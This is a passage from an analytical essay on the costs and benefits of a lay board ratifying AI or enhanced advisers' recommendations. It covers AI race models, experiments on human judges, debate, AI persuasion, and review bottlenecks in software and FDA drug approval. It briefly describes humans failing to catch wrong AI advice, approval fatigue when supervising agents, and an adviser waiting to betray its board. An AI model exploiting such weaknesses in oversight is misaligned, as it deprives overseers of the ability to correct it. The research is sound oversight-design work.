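| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The capability shares fall so far because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a lab that slows down will soon have more of it. Halving the share from 50 to 25 per cent lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22.

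Restraint by one lab has a weak effect. If one lab alone adopts the common rule's share, its rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 per cent and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That is about a quarter of the reduction if the rule bound every lab. Like Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, Gan also finds that more competitors make matters worse. The racing hurdle is 5.0 per cent for two labs and 10.6 per cent for four.

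### A break-even test for approval

Gan's hurdles can be used to test ratification: a step that delays a project by d months is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by more than d times the relevant hurdle. For the delay of four months a year in the opening example, the reduction must exceed 0.33 under the racing hurdle and 0.01 under the common rule's hurdle.

Gan states the racing hurdle as if every lab's hazard fell by the same amount. If only the project with a board becomes safer, the shared hazard falls by a third as much, or 0.11. The board would then have to lower the combined risk from 75 to about 72 per cent for its four-month delay to be in the project's own interest. If all three labs had boards under a common rule, a reduction from 75 to 74.7 per cent would be enough. The same review can therefore be far too slow for a lab in a race but easily worth the delay for the industry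 as a whole.

A project founded to survive the AI transition might ignore the commercial prize, and its hurdle would then be 0.75 per cent. Its staff may still want to finish first because they trust themselves more than their rivals. Gan's model leaves out that motive because, in the model, a lab that finishes safely does nothing to stop a rival's catastrophe. If a careful winner would restrain the others, the hurdle should be higher by the value of that restraint.

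Some of the safety a board provides may also be lost if the project responds by speeding up. When every lab's safety share rises from 5 to 25 per cent in Gan's model, the racing labs increase their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. Their risk falls to 54 per cent, whereas a common rule with the same safety share would cut it to 4 per cent.

All these numbers describe a scenario. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that racing labs spend 50 per cent on capability, then sets κ so that they choose this share. The 8.3 per cent therefore follows from that assumption, and the large role of the contest is what remains after accounting for the other two forces. If the full-speed probability of catastrophe is 25 per cent instead of 75, the racing hurdle drops to 1.7 per cent.

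For some inputs the fit fails altogether:

- When the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50 per cent an equilibrium. The same danger falls in fewer months, so finishing early avoids more of it.
- Below a full-speed probability of about 12 per cent, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push the labs past 50 per cent without any prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 per cent, although those do not assume a full-speed takeoff.
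- The fit also fails if most of the danger (more than about 79 per cent) comes from having powerful systems in use and little of it from building new ones.

If safety research yields no knowledge, a month of delay has negative value, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. Only the errors an approval step caught could then justify its delay.

### When a rival's choice makes restraint rational

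Roussel and colleagues model two states that either race towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of losing control if they win, or pause to make it safe. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to succeed. A state that races while the other pauses gets a boost of B = 0.15/σ. The model sets the value of a safe win at 1 and lets the loss from a catastrophe, C, be any multiple of that.

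A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if C is at least

(W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1.

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and q is the state's chance of losing when both behave alike. It pauses even if the rival races once C reaches

(0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, these formulas give the following thresholds:

| Smallest C at which a state pauses | States level | Frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 | Laggard |
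|---|---|---|---|
| If the rival also pauses | 1.6 | any | 3.6 |
| Even if the rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

At a C of 3, a frontrunner with this lead pauses whatever the laggard does, while the laggard keeps racing. Without the lead, it pauses only if it trusts the other side to pause too. A state that gradually loses its lead to slow approvals could therefore become unwilling to pause without that trust, even though its view of the danger hasn't changed. More uncertainty makes restraint easier. With σ at 0.2, the thresholds for evenly matched states fall to 0.8 and 2.2.

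Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the threat of catastrophe, however large, does not necessarily stop a race. In Tan's model the race is already under way, the winner takes nearly everything, and the winner and loser suffer the same catastrophe. That shared loss cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Tan's disagreement with Roussel and colleagues is about whether waiting makes a catastrophe less likely. A board's delay can prevent a disaster if its project is well ahead and would be the one to cause it, but delay gives little protection if a rival is about to deploy an unsafe system regardless.

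Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continuously. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a steady rate g between 0 and 1, where 1 is a firm's top speed. Catastrophe becomes possible once the more capable firm goes past the threshold. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh then compare the effective hazard, a constant risk equivalent to the rising risk of a race, with two cutoffs:

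- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint from a level start is not.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and "pacing", in which the firms keep to the safety threshold, are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

In the paper's worked example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, two level firms that pace together each get a payoff of 0.40, compared with 0.345 if they race. A small leader that slows down for a rival that never does gets 0.340, slightly less than it would get from racing. Whether a firm does better by slowing down therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do, so the same approval delay could be harmless against one rival and damaging against another.

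Fudenberg and Koh differ from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman on the effects of information. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each team chooses its safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only push it to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other over time, so information also lets them punish cheating. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build up a lead before anyone reacts, and pacing at intermediate risk holds only when that lag is short.

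Approval can slow a country's response to a breached agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country that discovers a breach must restart its own programme before the other side catches up. The paper's main example assumes no delay between discovery and restart, and the agreement remains supportable until month 18.9 of a pause. If the restart had to wait six weeks for a board's approval, the limit would be about month 13, based on interpolation between the paper's figures. A board might therefore want to decide in advance how to respond to a breach.

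### Outrunning the regulator

In the opening sum, every lost month does the same harm. Benson-Tilsen raises the possibility of a threshold instead, in a list of ways human enhancement could backfire, many of which he does not fully accept. He describes AI researchers and their regulators as in conflict. Beyond some point, the researchers may be able to continue dangerous work faster than anyone can prevent it, as has happened with tax evasion and media piracy. He expects enhancement to speed up research more than regulation, because research depends more on difficult ideas.

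If Gan is right, a regulator could fall slightly behind for years with little visible effect and then lose control quickly. The same could happen to a board that oversees enhanced advisers. This risk is a good reason to speed up approval but a weak reason to skip it, because a project that waives approval has already let its advisers escape regulation. Gan's results also suggest that the threshold, if there is one, depends on all the competitors, so one project's waiver would do little to keep the others under control.

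Mistakes made by rushing also lose ground to rivals. If a bad decision sends a project down a dead end for three months, a three-day review saves time when it prevents more than one such mistake in every 30 decisions. Suppose the advisers make that mistake one time in ten and the board catches half of them. Each review then prevents an average of 4.5 days of delay and takes 3. This holds only if the board rejects few good recommendations, and the saving disappears if the advisers err only one time in a hundred. Saving time therefore justifies review only for decisions where a mistake would take months to discover.

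### A wait is not a slower pace

None of these models includes a board. They represent caution as a safety level, a share of computing power or a choice to slow down. Waiting for a decision is a halt at one particular moment, and the moment matters a great deal. Gan's equations give a rough idea of how much. Assume that capability work stops for one month while safety research continues, that computing power does not grow in the meantime, and that the latest system stays in use:

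| When the one-month halt comes | Change in cumulative hazard |
|---|---|
| Start of the takeoff period | −0.11 |
| Month 15 | −0.035 |
| Month 17 | +0.12 |

A halt at the start lowers the hazard by more than the 0.083 required in a race. A halt at month 15 lowers it by less than that, but still by more than the 0.0075 required when there is no prize for speed and the 0.0025 required under a common rule. A halt at month 17 raises the hazard, because the project runs a very dangerous system for another month and has little development left to make safer. If the project switched that system off during the wait, the halt would instead lower the hazard by about 0.05.

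These figures account only for the passage of time. A board can also reject or amend a bad recommendation, and the break-even test requires an estimate of how much hazard that removes. No race model can provide this estimate, because it depends on how well people in a hurry can tell good advice from bad.

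## Experiments on people judging advice under time pressure

Several research groups have measured how well people in a hurry can tell good advice from bad. The adviser is nearly always an AI system, never an enhanced person, and often knows far more about the question than the person judging it. Otherwise, the participants only loosely resemble a board of lay ratifiers. Most are online volunteers who work alone, spend a few minutes on each question and lose at most a small bonus for a wrong answer. Board members would have colleagues, staff and perhaps six weeks to decide, and far more would be at stake.

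### What a deadline does

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked 316 people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by working through a page of rules. An AI adviser recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one (worth half a point) 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one otherwise. Everyone worked for 20 minutes, but half also saw timers, one of which suggested spending 60 seconds per alien.

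| | Score without / with timers | Seconds per alien without / with timers | Poor advice followed without / with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 | – |
| Advice shown with the question | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

"Poor" advice here means a wrong or second-best medicine. When the advice came with the question, people in a hurry followed poor advice much more often, as the economic models of deference would predict, but their average score hardly fell. Following the AI every time would have scored 70 per cent, so the participants' own judgement added about 7 points without timers and 4 with them. The margins of error are almost as large as the difference. A board that looked only at its average results could easily fail to notice that its members had stopped checking the advice.

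Under time pressure, people who had to answer before seeing the advice followed poor advice less often than those who saw it at once, but they took 14 seconds longer per alien. Swaroop and colleagues also split the participants into a more and a less deferential half. The less deferential half scored higher than both the AI and people without advice, while the more deferential half, when hurried, did not significantly beat the AI. How much each person deferred stayed stable through the session, but short personality questionnaires predicted it poorly, so a board that wanted independent members might have to watch candidates at work.

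An earlier experiment by the same group, with 159 people, switched the timers on and off every five minutes and found no significant rise in deference. People who had worked with a timer kept up their speed after it was switched off, which made the timed and untimed periods harder to compare. Practice may have made them faster, but habits from an emergency may also carry over into quieter periods.

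Time pressure doesn't always make people defer more to advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which people gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice and then had little time to reconsider. These people usually relied on the advice less. Hurried people may tend to keep whichever answer came first, whether it was the adviser's or their own.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) distinguishes ignoring right advice after a wrong first answer from giving up a right first answer for wrong advice. Time pressure made both mistakes more common, so hurried people became worse at telling good advice from bad. The same experiment threatened some participants with a loss of money. They spent 40 per cent longer on their first answer and 10 per cent longer on the advice, but their overall accuracy also fell. This makes it less likely that board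 members would judge much better simply because more was at stake.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) used a more realistic task from pathology, in which participants estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue with help from an AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, their reliance on its advice averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, over 280 assessments each. The difference is small, and their confidence barely changed.

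### How much wrong advice gets through

People often miss wrong advice even when they have several minutes to examine it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an AI model that they knew was usually but not always right. The model answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants spent about 7 minutes per question and raised their accuracy from 55 per cent to 71 per cent, but they would have reached 75 per cent by agreeing with the model every time.

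Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so the participant had no error to catch. In another 40, participants drew contradictory statements out of the model or worked out the answer from what they had learned by questioning it. Participants' questioning and reasoning therefore corrected about a fifth of the model's errors.

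In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. In 448 sessions, a single AI adviser argued for an answer that the experimenters had picked at random. Participants who started out right switched to the wrong answer in 51 per cent of the sessions where the adviser argued for it.

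Acceptance rates calculated from the published figures are almost the same in the two experiments:

| | Ended with the adviser's answer when it was right | Ended with the adviser's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | about 82% | 63% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 84% | 63% |

The close match is partly luck, since the tasks and the AI models differed. Both sets of judges could tell good advice from bad, but only weakly. The earlier example of a two-judge hierarchy assumed that a board would pass 80 per cent of good recommendations and 30 per cent of bad ones. At the measured rates, if three in four recommendations are good, approval is worthwhile when a bad decision loses more than about one and a half times what a good one gains. If 99 in 100 are good, a bad decision has to lose almost 50 times what a good one gains, and very few research decisions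 would lose that much.

A board with six weeks and expert staff should do better than a volunteer with seven minutes, but more investigation doesn't guarantee better judgment. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people checked an AI's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

### Many approvals and rare mistakes

A board that approves recommendations all day faces a different problem from one with a single deadline, because repeated approvals can wear down its attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own. These agents repeatedly ask for permission to continue, and users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers, for example, treat an agent's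 stated plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its automatic tests. Much of this evidence comes from users' own accounts, which are better evidence of boredom than of how many errors get through.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also recall the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As an automated system takes over more work, its human operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. Lay ratifiers could lose their skills in the same way if enhanced advisers did all the difficult research.

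Rare errors are especially easy to miss, as experiments on visual search show. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

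Later work by Wolfe's group found that rarity changes how readily people report a target but has little effect on their ability to see it. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped. This is one reason to plant test cases among a board's real ones. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported the same effect in radiologists, who missed 12 per cent of cancers in a test set where half the cases had cancer, but 30 per cent when the experimenters slipped the same cases into everyday screening, where cancer is rare. Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock found a similar pattern in 2018 among people sorting email, a task closer to reading recommendations than searching images is.

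A project can be safer with better advisers even if the board misses a larger share of their bad recommendations. At the miss rates for images, the board would miss 35 errors in 1,000 recommendations if half were bad, but only 3 if ten were bad. The board does contribute less as its advisers improve, however, because it catches 70 per cent of the bad recommendations instead of 93. The drop in missed errors is a large improvement if the advisers make only honest mistakes, but not if one of them is waiting for the right moment to betray the board.

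### Two advisers who argue opposite sides

In the example of a nine-member board, a second group of advisers might argue against a recommendation. AI researchers have tested a similar arrangement called debate, in which two equally capable advisers defend opposite answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. They usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single adviser defends one answer and the judge asks questions.

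Early results on debate were encouraging. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. Their accuracy rose with the skill of the debaters but fell with the skill of a single adviser. Akbir Khan and colleagues found a similar result with AI advisers in 2024. Human judges of debates were 88 per cent accurate, compared with 60 per cent without help. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges in the same work agreed more often with stronger single advisers, and so made more mistakes. A more capable single adviser can therefore leave the judge worse off if the adviser is arguing for something false.

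The advisers in those experiments could read a text that the judge could not, so an opponent could expose a false claim by quoting the passage that disproved it. In consultancy, where the judge hears from only one adviser, that adviser could leave the passage out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many judges' errors under human consultancy arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

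More recent experiments find smaller gains. Rahman and colleagues also ran 448 debates, in which all advisers had access to reference sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63 per cent to 70 per cent after a debate, and fell from 61 per cent to 60 per cent after a session with one adviser. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9 per cent of debates and 23 per cent of sessions with one adviser. Sceptical judges also did slightly better with debate, but that difference could be due to chance. Both formats had three rounds, and sessions averaged about 11 minutes across the two, so hearing both sides need not take much longer.

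In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns each of up to 100 words, so a judge could read a whole debate in a few minutes. Judges' accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent after a debate, but barely changed with a single adviser (51 per cent before, 49 after).

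That gain is less impressive than it looks because the debate group was right less than 50 per cent of the time at the start. The experimenters had chosen the judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. The group ended at only 58 per cent, and a board with that accuracy would be a weak safeguard against catastrophe.

Debate is least useful when the advisers have no evidence that the judge lacks. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which no information was hidden from AI judges, and debate did not consistently improve on their answering directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that consultancy may be an artificially weak comparison, because the experimenters force the single adviser to defend answers it would not otherwise endorse. Advisers who believe their recommendations would be a stronger comparison.

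The experiment by Recchia and colleagues comes closer to that standard, because it measured people against the model's own answers. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Their final accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they gained from consulting the model. An exploratory analysis found that the arguments helped when the model was wrong. People who had read both sides moved less towards the model's answer, and their stated confidence matched their accuracy less well.

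Hearing opposing arguments may therefore help a board catch more of its advisers' errors but make it less certain about good advice. The experiments also assign the sides, so there is always a dispute. If all the enhanced advisers agree, one of them will have to argue a case they think is false, and the board may be able to tell.

### Groups of judges

Most of these experiments use single judges, but Carro and colleagues also combined individual judgements into group decisions. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 46 per cent before the debate to 65 per cent after it, the best result for human judges. With simple majority voting, it rose from 43 per cent to 63 per cent.

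In another condition, groups of two to four people talked for 3 to 10 minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy stayed at about 62 per cent. Strangers in a short online chat have little to teach one another, so the result is weak evidence about a board whose members bring different expertise. Still, it suggests that a board in a hurry should collect independent votes before it schedules a meeting.

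Requiring a panel to agree may make it less accurate. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three copies of one AI model to reach a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answer 54 per cent of the time and those in the majority 5 per cent. Accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Panels of seven judges drawn from a mix of models improved from 58 to 64 per cent when they deliberated without having to agree. Human board members may also share blind spots if they all rely on one briefing from the advisers, even though they are not copies of one another.

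People's judgements were more likely to be right when they were confident. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61 per cent of judgements made after a debate were right, compared with 75 per cent of those made with a self-rated confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28 per cent of judgements reached that level of confidence, so a board that acted only when it felt this sure would leave most of its cases undecided.

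### Winning assent without being right

A very able adviser may be good at persuasion as well as research. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the first three, a listener rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000.

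The debaters shifted listeners' opinions by 8.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap only slightly. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

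Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they wrote. They averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Listeners could hardly tell when claims were false. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

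These results show that people can feel well informed by false claims. They do not show that listeners made bad decisions, because policy positions have no agreed right answer. An emulated adviser running faster than a human brain would have the AI's main advantage in live conversation, but a biologically enhanced adviser who types at an ordinary speed would not. Either could submit a file with hundreds of claims, more than a hurried board could check. The experiments did not test long written reports, or persuaders whom the listener already knew and trusted, as a board might come to trust its advisers.

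The effect extended to a decision with a small amount of money at stake. In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted listeners from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. A board might recover its own judgement in that time, but this would help only with decisions it could still reverse.

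## Records from regulators, ethics committees and firms

Company directors, drug regulators and ethics committees take weeks or months over a decision and have to answer for their mistakes, so they resemble a real board more than laboratory volunteers do. Their records help show whether organisations that decide slowly fall behind their rivals, and what happens to a review when the reviewers hurry.

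### Do slow deciders lose?

*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) compared executive teams at eight microcomputer firms while that industry was changing very quickly. The fast firms typically made major decisions in two to four months, while the slow firms took a year or more over similar ones. The fast teams used more information than the slow teams and considered more alternatives, which they compared side by side instead of one after another. They asked everyone for advice but relied mainly on one or two experienced colleagues. If a fast team couldn't agree, the chief executive and the manager most concerned decided, whereas slow teams tended to wait for agreement or an outside deadline.

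By these standards a six-week review is quick. A board that followed the advisers' work each week might also decide faster and with better information than one that waited for a finished file. But a study of eight firms can only suggest a hypothesis, and Eisenhardt presented the findings as propositions for others to test. The executives were also describing past decisions, and people may remember a success as more decisive than it was.

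Baum and Wally (2003), in *Strategic decision speed and firm performance*, collected data from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000 and found that fast decision-making predicted later growth and profit. Because they measured speed first, the result is less likely to come from executives at successful firms remembering their decisions as faster than they were, but another factor could still produce both speed and success. Cognitive ability may be one such factor. Wally and Baum (1994), in *Personal and Structural Determinants of the Pace of Strategic Decision-Making*, found in 151 firms that chief executives with greater cognitive ability decided faster, as did those with more tolerance for risk.

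If ability has a correlation of 0.5 with both speed and performance, speed and performance will have a correlation of 0.25 even if neither affects the other. Past success can also make them correlate, because a firm with plenty of cash can agree to an acquisition without persuading a bank, and successful firms often stay successful for years. A project with enhanced advisers and a board that is slow to ratify would have the ability without the speed. If ability was what made the fast firms succeed, the board's slowness would do less harm than the correlation suggests.

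The benefit of speed also seems to depend on the industry. William Judge and Alex Miller reported in 1991 that fast decisions went with better performance in biotechnology, but not in hospitals or textile firms, where conditions changed more slowly. Shepherd (2020) says the few studies of decision speed conflict, and considers it an open question whether speed helps or harms the quality of decisions. AI development is more like biotechnology than textiles, so the 1991 results give some reason to worry about slow approval, but they don't measure how much of a lead would be lost in a month of deliberation.

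Outsiders may press a board to hurry. Research reported by the University of Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business found that stock analysts penalise a new chief executive of a troubled company for moving either too fast or too slowly. When an insider takes over a company that is doing well, analysts simply prefer speed. A project with a comfortable lead might therefore get little credit for using some of it to deliberate.

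Moving fast can also create pressure to keep moving fast. *The speed trap* (2002), by Leslie Perlow, Gerardo Okhuysen and Nelson Repenning, draws on a 19-month study of an internet start-up. Its managers thought they had to move fast, so they made quick decisions, which committed them to growth that only more quick decisions could sustain. The pressure seemed to come from the market, but it came partly from their own earlier choices. Something similar could happen to an AI project that skips one review to protect its lead. If it then hires staff or promises investors a release date because of the time saved, it will find it harder to make time for the next review. One start-up can't show how common this is, but it does show how pressure to skip reviews could grow even if rivals' behaviour doesn't change.

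### Code that outruns its reviewers

Software firms are a closer parallel to an overloaded board, because AI tools have greatly increased the amount of work people submit for approval. A developer who wants to change a program usually opens a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues can review and discuss before merging it into the main code or rejecting it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 level. AI caused only part of that increase, and the researchers' main estimate of AI's effect is a factor of 1.46.

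Total volume rose 3.1 times, because more people were submitting code, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The published percentages give a rough picture of what happened to every 100 pull requests' worth of work:

| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | about 145 |
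| No person reviewed | 11 | about 100 |

The number of reviews with comments grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled per reviewer. The capacity for careful review seemed nearly fixed, and almost all the extra work did not receive it. Bartolucci and Vivo's rational reviewer responds to a growing queue in the same way. Automated AI reviewers made up part of the shortfall, and the share of pull requests they covered rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

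The company shortened its overall completion times by sending fewer changes to careful reviewers, which waiting times alone would not have shown. The slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit (a saved change to the code) to completion at the peak in 2025, and the figure then fell. Among pull requests that received comments from a person, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. A board that reported only its average latency could also appear to have improved because fewer decisions received careful review.

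Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, but the share it did not merge rose by two thirds, from 9 to 15 per cent.

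Much of the earlier review may therefore have been unnecessary, at least for catching errors that show up quickly. Reviewers may also have focused on the changes that needed it. But these measures don't capture security holes, outages or code that becomes hard to maintain, and the AI reviewers may have caught errors that people no longer looked for. If other enhanced advisers caught errors this way for a board, its error rate might not rise, but unenhanced people would no longer be doing the checking.

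*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. AI-assisted ones were reviewed less often, with a median gap of 8 percentage points. The gap disappears after adjusting for how much each contributor submits, so a few prolific people probably account for it. For "fleet operators", the contributors whose activity looks most automated, the review rate fell below 30 per cent. It was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so some of them already worked with little supervision.

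*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, where volunteers often review the code, 79 per cent of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who owned little of the existing code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Light review was sensible if these changes were mostly small and harmless, but a new adviser could easily exploit a board that treated newcomers this way.

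Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at what reaches users. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, and matched each one with a similar developer from a year earlier. These are the cumulative effects of adopting all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
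|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Most of the extra work is lost between writing code and releasing a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute this to the human work at later stages, including review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which is low enough that extra code is a poor substitute for more human work on it. The earlier formula for AI research is similar but not identical. In that formula, if AI handled nine tenths of the tasks, an elasticity of 0.25 would limit a laboratory to about 22 times what its people could do alone.

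Review is only one possible cause of the shortfall. Developers also have to choose what to build, then test and support it. They may also put more changes into each release. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use, so a shortage of worthwhile ideas or interested customers could matter as much as a shortage of reviewers. Faster approval would not help a project whose advisers had run out of good proposals.

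### Deadlines for new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it, and since 1992 it has collected fees from drug companies in return for promising to meet deadlines. It agreed to decide 90 per cent of standard applications within 10 months and priority ones within six. No law requires it to meet these deadlines. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

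In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied whether drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more dangerous than others, as measured by later withdrawals or "black box" warnings, the strongest the agency puts on a label. They first found these problems in 14 per cent of near-deadline drugs and 3 per cent of the rest. The FDA could not reproduce these figures, and Clark Nardinelli, one of its economists, wrote a letter in response. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said the agency had missed many as well. The corrected figures are 15 per cent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 per cent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

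That is about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. With so few cases, the 10-point difference could be anywhere from roughly 2 to 18 percentage points, allowing for chance alone, and a handful of disputed warnings could change it noticeably.

Douglas Throckmorton of the FDA's drug centre raised another objection, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. He said the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. If so, the comparison group would be small and unusual. But only 88 of Carpenter's 314 drugs count as near-deadline, so the two sides were probably counting differently.

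Riskier drugs might also be harder to review, which would push their approvals closer to the deadline. The calendar offers a way to test this, since a drug's risk does not depend on how close a holiday is. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. In a chart from the paper, published by the American Economic Association, December accounts for 15 per cent of US approvals, almost twice the average for other months.

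Drugs approved in these surges had significantly more reported hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially those that reviewers had rushed most. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators hurry to meet informal targets and review less strictly as a result. Regulators choose which files to finish before a holiday, so the test is not perfect, but the difficulty of the drugs alone does not easily explain the pattern. A board that met on the last Friday of every month could create the same problem.

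A drug review can be short without being rushed. Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied 222 medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Safety problems after approval were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved near the review deadline, but less than half as frequent among those reviewed in under 200 days, probably because some applications are clear enough for reviewers to finish early. However, *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* cites other studies that link accelerated approval or a shorter wait to more safety problems. Speed may not be the cause, since the fastest approvals often go to drugs for seriously ill patients and may require less evidence.

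Even if deadlines led the FDA to approve more unsafe drugs, they may have done more good than harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access under the fee system saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs the FDA approved under the system and later withdrew took away at most about 56,000 years of life. That calculation works for medicines because the harm from one bad drug is limited and the FDA can withdraw it. A board that approved the release of an unsafe AI system might not be able to correct its mistake.

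### Going to the front of the queue

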